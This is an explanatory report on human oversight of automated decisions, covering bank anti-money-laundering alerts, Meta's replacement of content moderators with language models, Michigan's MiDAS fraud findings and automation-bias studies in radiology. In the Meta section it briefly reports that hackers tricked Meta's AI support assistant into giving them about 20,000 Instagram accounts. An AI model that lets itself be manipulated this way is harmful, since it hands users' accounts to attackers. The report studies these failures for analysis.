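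Banks must keep each report and its supporting documents for five years. But FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with the banking regulators, says that banks don't have to document a decision not to file a report, and that a short statement is usually enough if they choose to. Wipfli's *New SAR guidance* points out that in past enforcement actions, regulators ordered banks to improve this kind of record. Banks may also want the records for themselves, since a closed alert with no stated reason is of little use for training analysts or software.

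The examiners' manual calls for managers to explain their thresholds and test them periodically, and for independent validation of monitoring systems. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other regulators, replaced a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models. The new guidance recommends comparing a model's output with real outcomes, which is difficult because banks rarely learn them. It isn't binding. It covers neither simple rule-based software nor generative or agentic AI, so banks have to decide for themselves how to test an agent that researches alerts.

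Regulators have also proposed giving banks credit for using AI effectively, according to Paul Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*. Supervisors would focus on significant or systemic failures instead of isolated ones. These rules were still proposals in late October 2026.

### Closing low-risk alerts automatically

Letting software close some alerts could give analysts more time for cases like the landscaper's. Reviewing 16 million alerts at 20 minutes each takes 5.3 million hours, or the full-time work of about 3,300 people, and most of the alerts uncover nothing suspicious. Supporters can also argue that every threshold already acts as automatic closure, because nobody reviews the transactions below it. U.S. Bank's caps hid far more suspicious activity than a well-tested closure system might.

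Suppose a bank has 100,000 low-risk alerts a year, each review costs $20 and failing to file a necessary report costs $10,000. Even with flawless reviewers, reviewing an alert is worth the cost only if the chance that it warrants a report is above one in 500. To show with 95% confidence that the average chance is lower than that, the bank would have to review about 1,500 randomly chosen alerts and find none that warranted a report. Closing the other 98,500 without review would save about 33,000 hours, or a year's work for 20 people.

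The $10,000 figure is invented, however, and a bank would struggle to replace it with a real one, because most missed reports might have made no difference to law enforcement while one might have exposed a trafficking ring. The bank would also bear little of that harm, so its estimate might mainly reflect the risk of a fine.

A stronger objection to automatic closure, as with unread mammograms, is that nobody is likely to notice an alert that software wrongly closed. By contrast, an official can dismiss a report that software wrongly filed. The OCC's letter permits only automatic filing, so it is a weak precedent for automatic closure.

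Launderers also adapt. Structuring exists because criminals know about the $10,000 limit, and they could similarly test small transfers to learn which patterns a bank ignores. A sample of last year's alerts wouldn't reveal a method criminals adopted this year. Banks could keep reviewing a random share of the alerts the software would close, and could send repeat alerts on the same account to a person.

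A cautious bank could first let the software recommend closures while analysts continue to review every alert, much as the Córdoba trial kept standard double reading alongside AI triage. Experienced investigators could then examine the alerts on which the software and the analysts disagreed.

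## Reviewing posts on Facebook and Instagram

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has long paid thousands of contractors to judge posts that its software couldn't. In 2026 it began giving much of that work to large language models. People usually find out when one of their posts is removed, and they can appeal.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether this has improved the results. Whether a post breaks the rules may depend on a joke, a friendship or local slang, and Meta itself writes the rules, enforces them and counts its own mistakes.

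### Who reviewed posts before 2026

Meta trained classifiers to predict whether a post contained, for example, hate speech or graphic violence. Meta (2022) explains that separate software then used these predictions to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a reviewer. According to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020), the software removed posts automatically when there was "an extremely high likelihood of violation".

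Contractors judged many of the posts that software couldn't classify confidently, as well as some that users had reported. Meta's *How review teams work* (2024) gives bullying as an example of a violation that software may not identify confidently, because it often depends on the relationship between the people involved. A teenager's comment of "you're dead tomorrow" under a classmate's photo might be a threat or a joke about a football match. The software sent such posts to reviewers who knew the language and the policy, and these reviewers could pass the hardest ones to specialists at Meta.

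Meta said that more than 15,000 reviewers worked in over 80 languages. They could see only a small fraction of what users posted. If each reviewer checked 400 items a day, they would check 6 million. Users produce hundreds of billions of posts, comments and other items a quarter, or at least 2 billion a day, so reviewers would see at most about 0.3% of them.

Meta therefore ranked the posts awaiting review by how much harm they could do, how fast they were spreading and how likely they were to break the rules (Meta, 2024). Chow's rule, by contrast, uses only the machine's uncertainty. A post with a 10% chance of being a threat and a million expected viewers would cause 100,000 harmful views on average. One with a 50% chance and 100 expected viewers would cause 50, so the first deserves attention sooner even though the software is less uncertain about it.

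Low-priority reports sometimes got no human review. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) describes a message in which Meta told users it hadn't been able to review their reports because of the high volume.

### Meta's March 2026 plan

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of these vendors and says the new tools are built on large language models. Meta said the tools can understand slang, coded words and emoji, and work in languages spoken by 98% of people online.

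It planned to make the change over "the next few years", and only where the new systems consistently did better than its existing methods. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) adds that it compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before using it. People will keep these tasks:

- writing the policies
- designing, training and evaluating the AI systems, and monitoring their performance
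- making the most complex and consequential decisions, including final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement

Only the last of these involves deciding individual cases. Users can still appeal when Meta removes a single post, but Meta doesn't promise in its list that a person will decide those appeals.

Meta said that in early tests the new systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. They also found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. In another case, AI detected that somebody had logged in to an account from a new place, changed the password and edited the profile. A reviewer might see nothing wrong with any one of these actions, but together they suggested that someone had stolen the account.

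Most of Meta's examples involve fraud, theft or impersonation, where investigators can often establish the facts, such as whether a shop's website is genuine. These tests are weaker evidence of how well the systems judge satire or political insults.

Meta also argues that AI suits areas where criminals constantly change their tactics, but criminals can adapt to AI too. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that hackers broke into about 20,000 Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI support assistant. That assistant does a different job from the moderation systems, but its failure is a reason to test how those systems handle people trying to fool them.

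### How fast models are replacing reviewers

The change has been faster than "the next few years" suggested. By June 2026, language models had replaced about half of all requests for human review, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, also summarising the report, says Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The articles by heise online, The Decoder and Hutchinson all rely on the *Financial Times*, so they don't independently confirm its figures.

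Hutchinson's headline says that Meta will replace 90% of its review staff, but the figure refers to review requests, and only for some types of content. Staff time may fall by much less. If 900 out of 1,000 requests take 30 seconds each and the other 100 take five minutes each, software that handles the 900 quick ones saves only 47% of the reviewers' time.

Contractors are the first to lose work, because Meta isn't renewing some vendors' contracts. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* says that Meta also cut 8,000 of its own jobs in May 2026, including some on the integrity teams that deal with problems such as hate speech and disinformation. The *Financial Times* reported that automating moderation could save Meta billions of dollars a year and help pay for its AI investments. Meta denies that cost is the motive and says the models do better work.

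### Meta's test results and its employees' accounts

Meta says its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people, on average, and find 10% more violations. It repeated these figures in November 2026 when employees criticised the change in the *Guardian*. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises the *Guardian* story. Employees say that the AI misses nuance, especially outside English, and removes posts that it shouldn't. They also say that users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected. One employee tried to contact teams about a problem and found that Meta had disbanded them.

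The employees described the remaining groups as "skeleton teams", but summaries of the *Guardian* story differ on how much Meta cut them. Harrison Dupré says that some have half or two-thirds of their former staff, while bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) says that Meta cut some by half or two-thirds.

Meta's figures, if correct, amount to a modest improvement. Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 correctly and 100 by mistake. The new systems, with 10% more correct removals and 13% fewer mistaken ones, would remove 990 posts correctly and 87 by mistake. Precision would rise from 90% to 91.9%, and about one removal in twelve would still be wrong.

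The employees could be right about languages other than English even if Meta's average is accurate. Suppose people make 100 mistakes in a test, 90 on English posts and 10 on Amharic ones. If the AI makes 70 mistakes in English and 17 in Amharic, it makes 13% fewer overall but 70% more in Amharic. Meta's results suggest uneven performance. If the reduction of over 60% for sexual solicitation is part of the 13% average, then in some other areas the AI must have reduced mistakes by less than 13%, or it made more mistakes than people did.

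An outsider can't settle this from Meta's statement, which omits the number of mistakes, results by language or policy, how experienced the people in the comparison were, and which model was tested. Meta had used Google's Gemini for moderation, but by June it had told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark. The same 13% and 10% figures appeared in the June news reports and again in November, when Meta attributed them to its "latest tests".

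The employees' accounts are anonymous and don't include error rates, and each person may know only part of the operation. People whose colleagues have lost their jobs also have reason to notice the replacement's failures, although they may be the only ones able to see those failures.

Outside counts don't fill these gaps. The monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the earlier monthly rate. But the 2026 count starts in January, before Meta announced its plan, and part of the rise could be due to more people reporting takedowns to the group. The counts also don't show how many takedowns were mistakes.

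### What Meta's regular reports measure

Meta also publishes its precision, the share of removals that were correct. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% and 92% for the first half of 2026. Precision improved on Instagram, but these figures combine the work of reviewers, language models and older classifiers, so they don't show how much the language models contributed.

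Meta also says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. This figure is much lower than one removal in ten because it gives the same mistakes as a share of all content, not just of removals. If users produce 200 billion items in a quarter, 0.1% is 200 million.

A good overall figure can hide poor results in a small category, as with the rare failures in Scania's truck records. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of spam items a quarter but fewer than 10 million items for violence and incitement. If Meta removed 300 million items for spam with 92% precision and 8 million for violence and incitement with 70% precision, overall precision would still be 91.4%. Meta calculates precision separately for each kind of violation when it estimates how many removals were wrongful. Publishing those separate figures would help outsiders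 more than the average does.

Precision also leaves out violations that were never removed. To account for these, Meta estimates prevalence, the share of views that are of content that breaks its rules. It credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. But Meta had announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that AI would also help to measure prevalence from the next report onward. Part of the fall could therefore come from the new method, in which one AI system helps to evaluate another.

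### Why posts are hard to judge

Small differences in wording can reverse the right decision. Meta (2022) gives an example with three nearly identical images of a health headline. The headline in the first image is false, and the second image is a screenshot of the first with a computer's menu bar at the top. In the third, two changed words make the headline true. Software has to match images loosely enough to catch the screenshot without also removing the true headline.

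In other cases, the same words can mean different things depending on the speaker or the setting. A racial slur may be an attack from one person and a statement of pride from another. "What a lovely peaceful evening" under a video of a burning police car could be a complaint about rioters, a joke or approval. To tell which, a reviewer may need to read the replies, look at the author's earlier posts and know what happened in that city the night before.

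Posts are also harder to review because an ordinary word can become an ethnic insult in one region but stay harmless in another. Meta has therefore sent posts to reviewers who speak the language, such as Tagalog posts to Tagalog speakers. Language models are trained on text in many more languages than any reviewer can read, but a model that supports a language may still not recognize its most recent slang.

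Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) said that reviewers tended to make better decisions than software on ambiguous posts. That comparison was with older classifiers. Today's language models interpret context much better, and people misread jokes too, so the comparison is weak evidence for having a person review every ambiguous post.

The rules also change, and a new rule can immediately change the right decision on a post. In March 2026, Meta said that it would remove posts about QAnon and Antifa if they also contained signs of a threat. Meta trained its new models partly on reviewers' past decisions, which followed the old rules. Like the Bureau of Labor Statistics when its injury codes changed, Meta needs people to work out how the new rule applies to real cases. Meta can put the revised rule in a language model's instructions, so the model may need fewer new examples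 than the Bureau's software did.

Meta's managers have to decide what the rules should be, because no model can derive them from the posts alone. Some people would remove a cruel joke about a politician to protect its target, and others would leave it up to protect political speech. The managers' choice determines which of the model's decisions count as mistakes.

Meta also chooses how confident its filters must be before they remove a post. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the filters would need "much higher confidence" (Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). For less serious violations, Meta would wait for users to complain. It later reported about 50% fewer enforcement mistakes in the United States, but Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that the company didn't explain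 how it calculated the figure. A higher threshold should reduce wrongful removals, but it also leaves up more posts that break the rules.

Even the ground truth in Meta's statistics comes from people's judgments. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), people label a sample of removed content, and sometimes two people label the same item. If they disagree, a third decides, so the label treated as correct can be one that only two of the three chose. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the rise to changes in reviewers' training and procedures, which affected how they labelled the samples, so users may not have seen more of this content than before.

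### The Oversight Board's position

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review some of its moderation decisions, conditionally supports the use of language models. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users and better moderation in languages that Meta has served poorly. They warned that AI still handles sarcasm, humour and coded language poorly, and that mistakes could be disastrous in a fast-moving crisis. They asked Meta to publish its test results across cultures and conflict zones, and called for regular audits and independent oversight.

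The Oversight Board's first case about a disabled account, decided in June 2026, shows that missed violations can matter as much as wrongful removals. *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case* describes an Instagram account with over 70,000 followers that had posted images of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta didn't review these threats promptly. It acted after she complained to Meta employees she knew, and found the threats only on a second review. The Board agreed that Meta was right to disable the account, but criticised the delay, which had put the journalist at risk. Most people who receive threats don't know anyone at Meta, so they depend on the ordinary reporting system.

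The Board, which had received more than 750 public comments, also asked Meta to tell users what part automation played in disabling their accounts, let them explain their appeals in writing and prioritize human review in borderline cases. Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* quotes the Board as saying that many users thought no person had reviewed their case, even on appeal. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users wrongly banned from Facebook and Instagram can often appeal only to more AI.

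These complaints seem to conflict with Meta's promise that people make the final decision on such appeals. Both the complaints and the promise could be accurate if AI rejects most appeals early and few users reach the final stage. Meta could clear this up by telling each user whether a person reviewed their appeal and publishing how many appeals people decide. European Union law bars large platforms from deciding users' complaints by automated means alone.

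The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (October 2026) announced a study of how companies should use large language models for this work. The Board has early access to Meta's new system, so it may be able to check claims that outsiders can't. But the access is confidential, and the value of the Board's report will depend partly on how much evidence it can publish.

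### The harm to moderators

Sparing people from disturbing material is one of the best reasons to automate moderation. In *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026), Lynda Ouazar, who moderated videos at TikTok for three years, says the work involved pornography, terrorism, rape, self-harm and the sexual exploitation of children. The digital rights group EFF says moderators often do such work for little pay and with devastating effects on their mental health. Meta has outsourced some of its moderation to Kenya, where its longtime contractor Sama has been accused of mistreating poorly paid staff.

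Automation is easiest to justify when the same material appears repeatedly. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta's platforms sent over 2 million reports about shared or re-shared images and videos of child sexual abuse to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the designated US clearing house. Once a person has identified such a video, software can recognise copies of it, so there is little reason to make anyone else watch them.

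However, automation may not help the reviewers who remain. If 15,000 reviewers each see 20 disturbing posts a day, cutting both the reviewers and the posts they check by 90% would reduce the total seen from 300,000 to 30,000, but each of the 1,500 people left would still see 20. Each would see more if software took mainly the milder posts. Meta plans to keep people in charge of reports to law enforcement, which can involve some of the worst material. EFF points out that the people who train AI models face similar harm.

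Sparing moderators from trauma is a weak reason to automate decisions about sarcasm or political insults, which are seldom traumatic to read. Footage of a massacre is a harder case, because a person may have to watch it to tell whether it is propaganda or evidence of a war crime. Meta could reduce the harm of that work with shorter shifts, blurred images and counselling. Automation that replaces moderators spares them the material but also ends their pay, so better conditions may suit some of them more.

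### TikTok's cuts

TikTok is making a similar change. In August 2025, it announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. It removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026 and says automated technology made over 97% of these removals.

TikTok's 97% and Meta's reported 50% measure different things, so they don't show which company has automated more of its moderation. TikTok's figure is a share of removed videos, while Meta's is a share of the requests that would once have gone to people. TikTok's figure would be the same if its software removed 97 obvious violations and people spent all day on the other three. The remaining 3% of 188 million is about 5.6 million videos, or 62,000 a day. The 97% also doesn't measure how many of the automatic removals were mistakes or how many harmful videos stayed up.

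## Michigan's automated findings of unemployment fraud

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software to determine that people had committed fraud, fine them and begin collecting the money, often without an employee looking at the case. The agency later reviewed these findings and reversed most of them. It also reversed 44% of the findings in cases that had gone to an investigator, so the lack of human review was only part of the problem.

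The software was the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). Carr writes in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the state was short of money after the 2008 economic crisis, and that its auditor had found the unemployment agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. The state's request for bids required a system that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention", according to the *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

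### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan law defined fraud as getting too much in benefits through an intentional misrepresentation. MiDAS looked for possible overpayments by comparing people's benefits with the wages employers reported each quarter. An employer could also start a case by objecting to a claim, for example by reporting that a worker had quit. MiDAS searched six years of records, so many of the people it flagged had long since stopped receiving benefits.

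It then posted a questionnaire to the person's online account or mailed it to their last known address. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, the form asked whether the person had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. None of the eight possible answers to the second question was that the person had been eligible. MiDAS treated "I needed the money" as proof of fraud, even if the person had answered "no" to the first question. Judge Batchelder's dissent in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, a 2023 appeals court decision available on FindLaw, adds that only the answer "Other" took a case out of the automatic process.

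MiDAS also treated failure to answer a questionnaire as proof of fraud. People had 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper, but many never saw the questionnaire. The emails told them to check their accounts but didn't mention fraud, and the agency kept mailing letters to addresses from which earlier letters had been returned.

Not replying is weak evidence of fraud in these conditions. Suppose the agency sends questionnaires to 1,000 people, of whom 200 committed fraud. If 80% of the fraudsters and 60% of the others don't reply, the 640 who don't reply include 160 fraudsters and 480 other people. Accusing all 640 would be wrong 75% of the time, only slightly better than the 80% error rate from accusing everyone who got a questionnaire.

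After a finding of fraud, MiDAS billed the claimant for the benefits, with interest of 1% a month and, if the benefits came to $500 or more, a penalty of four times their value. Patti Jo Cahoo, who says she didn't know about her questionnaire, got a bill for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. If a claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, the agency could take the money from their tax refunds and wages.

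### Fixed rules, not machine learning

MiDAS applied "logic trees", sets of if-then rules that the agency wrote and a contractor, FAST Enterprises, programmed. It did not learn to recognise fraud from past cases. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* calls it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The contractors said that it used no AI, and the people suing them never claimed that it did.

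Rules like these give a yes or no instead of a confidence score, so the agency could not use scores to pick out doubtful cases for people to check. But rules are easier to inspect than a trained model, and one competent review of them could have prevented more errors than thousands of reviews of individual cases. Anyone who read the logic trees could see that an unanswered questionnaire led to a finding of fraud. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the agency, testified that he had recommended against the fraud rules and that his advice was not followed.

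MiDAS's worst rule divided a worker's quarterly wages evenly among the quarter's 13 weeks if the employer didn't report weekly earnings. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* gives the example of Kevin Grifka, who earned $9,407.13 in 2015 before losing his job in early February. The agency claimed he had earned $723.62 in every week of the quarter, including those when he was out of work. This made an honest claim for benefits look like an attempt to hide wages.

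The district court didn't object to using averages to investigate overpayments. An average can help identify which employers to ask for weekly figures, but it can't show that someone worked in a particular week, let alone that they lied about it.

### The state's review and the 93% figure

The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (August 2017) gave the results of a review of every unappealed fraud finding from the period. The total reversed comes from SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*.

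| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Begun by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% (43,928) |

The widely quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier, smaller review. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state had reviewed 22,427 automatic findings and overturned 20,965 of them. If the 40,195 findings in the table include this batch, as they appear to, the agency reversed only about 74% of the other 17,768.

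Many accounts apply the 93% error rate to all of the findings. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft*, for example, applies it to more than 60,000. The agency's director still quoted it without qualification in December 2023, in *UIA Director Dale's letter to the OAG*. The agency reversed 43,928 of the 62,784 findings. If 93% had been wrong, it would have reversed about 58,400.

Carr and Kohl also say that MiDAS wrongly accused 40,000 people. That number seems to come from an early estimate of everyone in the cases under review, published in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Talent Investment Agency hotline will help people accused of unemployment insurance fraud* (2017) before the review was complete. The final count was 49,910, including people whose findings the agency upheld.

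In most of the reversed cases, the agency still concluded that the person had been overpaid, but without intending fraud. Its reviewers also overturned every finding that rested on a person's failure to reply, and some of those people may have committed fraud. The 85% is therefore better evidence of how many findings lacked adequate proof than of how many people were innocent.

### What the 44% shows about investigators

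The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency didn't refer cases to investigators at random, so the difference between the 85% and 44% reversal rates doesn't show that investigators prevented about half of the errors. According to the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant. Many of the computer-only findings were based on a claimant's failure to respond, and the review overturned all of those. Referred cases would probably have had a lower reversal rate even if the investigators had prevented no errors.

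It is also unclear how much people did in some cases. The agency once estimated that only about 14.8% of its fraud findings might have been automatic, but computer-only findings make up 64% of the total in the table. The figures may differ because of what counts as human involvement. MiDAS recorded either an employee's username or the word "batch" beside each stage of a case. In Kristen Mendyk's case, an agency witness said that an examiner had made the findings. The records show that an employee opened the case, but the decision and closure are marked "batch" and happened within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

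The best evidence about the investigators' mistakes is the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on 14,454 cases with some staff involvement. The agency reversed the fraud finding in 6,872 of them, or 47.5%. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding relied on averaging wages, a practice the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. The agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Another 15% of the reversals were due to new information from the claimant.

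A single bad rule, averaging, caused most of the reversals in cases that staff had handled (roughly 4,950). The agency reversed about 1,920 of the other 9,500 findings, or 20%.

### Why reviewers repeated the rule's mistakes

Employees who decided cases used the same logic trees as the software. An investigator who followed the agency's policy on Grifka's wages would have divided $9,407.13 by 13 to get $723.62 and confirmed the overpayment. A second investigator would have agreed, and neither would have misapplied the policy. A manager who saw that people and software almost always agreed might have concluded that both were accurate.

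In the cost rule, d, the chance that a reviewer corrects an error, is therefore close to zero for errors caused by a bad fraud rule that reviewers also follow. Suppose such a rule causes 72% of wrong findings, and reviewers catch 80% of the rest. They would catch about 22% of all wrong findings. Training them to catch every error that the rule doesn't cause would raise this only to 28%.

To catch the error in Grifka's case, an investigator would have needed information the rule left out, such as his payslips, and permission to decide against the rule. CSG, a consulting company that advised the agency, had recommended that MiDAS only suggest decisions and that an examiner review each one. Under this plan, examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree, which would have made it easier to agree. CSG also wanted to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because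 the penalties seemed too harsh, though that hesitation may have protected some innocent people.

Appeals were a weak safeguard too. People who didn't know about a finding couldn't appeal it in time, and appeals resolved only 4,955 of the roughly 67,700 fraud findings, or 7%. Still, the backlog of appeals was a sign of trouble. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that it peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, although not all of these were about fraud.

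### Who gained from the penalties and who paid for the errors

The agency saved money on staff and took in more from penalties, while the people it wrongly accused suffered most of the harm from its mistakes. Undark reports that the agency laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud. According to Michigan Public's *State review*, the fund that received penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. Legislators took $10 million from the fund to help balance the state budget.

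The agency had little financial reason to look for its own mistakes, though these figures don't show that officials wanted false findings. Some of the penalties were justified, and the state did have a problem with overpayments.

The cost rule includes all losses from a wrong decision, whoever bears them. Suppose the state collects an average of $3,000 from each wrongly accused person, who also suffers $1,000 of other harm, such as legal costs or a lost job. A review costs $100 and corrects half of the wrong findings. If 85% of findings are wrong, the average review prevents $425 of the other harm. The review is therefore worth its cost even if the $3,000 counts only as a transfer from the person to the state. But the agency spends $100 on the average review and loses $1,275 in revenue.

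The harm was often much greater than $1,000. Brian Russell, an electrician, lost an $11,000 tax refund, declared bankruptcy and went without some of his diabetes treatment before a judge dismissed the charge. Carmelita Colvin, whose employer had wrongly reported that she quit, lost the chance of a job at a sheriff's office because of the fraud charge, which a judge dismissed nearly six years after the agency made it. More than a thousand of the accused filed for bankruptcy.

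Complaining was difficult. The state auditor found that the agency left about 90% of more than 260,000 calls unanswered in one month of 2014, according to Undark. The unanswered calls also kept the agency from hearing about errors that its records didn't reveal.

### Changes after August 2015

The agency turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after employees told its director that MiDAS was finding fraud too often. Staff have made the decisions since then. A month after the change, the Department of Labor warned that an automated system is not allowed to decide that someone committed fraud. The director replied that the agency could find no such limit in the regulations.

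Michigan's legislature responded with *House Bill No. 4982* (2016), which required more notice and examination before a finding of fraud. State law now prohibits fraud findings based only on computer-identified discrepancies. Legislators also cut the penalty from 400% of the benefits to 100%, which Kohl notes is still among the highest in the country. The lower penalty reduces both the harm from each remaining mistake and the revenue the state gains from it.

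In February 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency settled a federal lawsuit. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) says that the agreement formalized its new practices. The agency later refunded about $20.8 million. In January 2024, a state court approved a separate $20 million settlement to compensate about 3,000 people for other losses as well. The state has also hired Deloitte to replace MiDAS for $78 million.

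Other claimants had less success in court. In the 2023 appeal, the majority ruled that two of the agency's former supervisors were immune from the suit, partly because the remaining plaintiffs could have appealed before the state took their money. The judges said they would have ruled the same way if employees had run the whole process, but they agreed that it made no sense to let a computer program judge a person's intent.

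Some people were still paying years later. In March 2020, the director of a University of Michigan law clinic testified that the agency was still pursuing nearly 20,000 of the people MiDAS had charged. That number is close to the 18,856 findings the agency upheld in its review, so the remaining dispute may largely be about whether the agency was right to uphold them.

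## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's mistakes

Michigan's investigators confirmed many wrong fraud findings because they followed the same rules as the software. Reviewers elsewhere are usually free to disagree with the machine, and experiments can measure how often they do so when it is wrong. When researchers know the right answers, they can count the errors people correct (d in the cost rule) and the correct answers people change to wrong ones (f).

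### Planted errors in mammogram ratings

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

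| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Approximate accuracy over the 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is the average of the other two, weighted by the number of right and wrong suggestions. Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%, so only the very experienced radiologists did better than the supposed machine, and by a small margin. The inexperienced radiologists corrected about 20% of the wrong ratings and changed about 20% of the right ones to wrong ones. By the cost rule, even free reviews from them would be worthwhile only if more than half of the suggestions were wrong.

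The experiment probably exaggerates the harm. A rating one step away from the right one counted as an error, even if it would not have changed the patient's care. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, notes that the researchers did not test the radiologists without AI, so the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may simply have been harder to rate.

### Missing marks and false marks

In an experiment published in July 2026, 10 readers judged a set of mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The final analysis covered 60 cases. In the 14 where the tool had failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less intently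 with AI, making 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47.

False marks did much less damage. Among healthy women whose images the tool had wrongly marked, specificity rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it, meaning that readers recalled fewer of these women. This may be because the tool showed a suspicion score beside each mark. On one normal mammogram, the scores were only 10% and 35%, and the number of readers who wrongly marked it fell from six to two.

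These results are compatible with the screening trials in which AI support raised cancer detection. Suppose a tool marks 90 of 100 cancers, and readers find about four of the 10 unmarked ones instead of the seven they would have found without the tool. They still find more cancers overall if the marks help them find at least four more of the 90. The tool in the experiment missed 14 of 40 cancers because the researchers chose the cases to include many errors.

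Inexperienced readers of medical scans may find an AI's false marks harder to dismiss than experienced readers do. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries. When the AI had falsely marked scans, the share of these scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%.

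People can also be more sceptical of a machine than of a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) compared second readers who followed an AI first reader with those who followed a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion had come from AI. But the AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers, and final accuracy was lower with an AI first reader (80.8%) than with a human one (85.0%).

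### Growing agreement in a hospital system

Experiments last hours or weeks, while reviewers may work with the same software for years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked nearly 400 radiologists and over 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The share of AI-reported clots that the radiologists rejected fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year.

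This could mean that the radiologists had learned when the AI was right, or had stopped checking it as carefully. If 20% of the reported clots were false, a radiologist who rejected only 12% of the reports would be accepting at least 8 false ones in every 100. If only 10% were false, rejecting 30% would have meant overruling many correct reports. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but mortality is a crude measure of diagnostic errors. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings while others accepted nearly all of them, so some must have been wrong unless their cases were very different.

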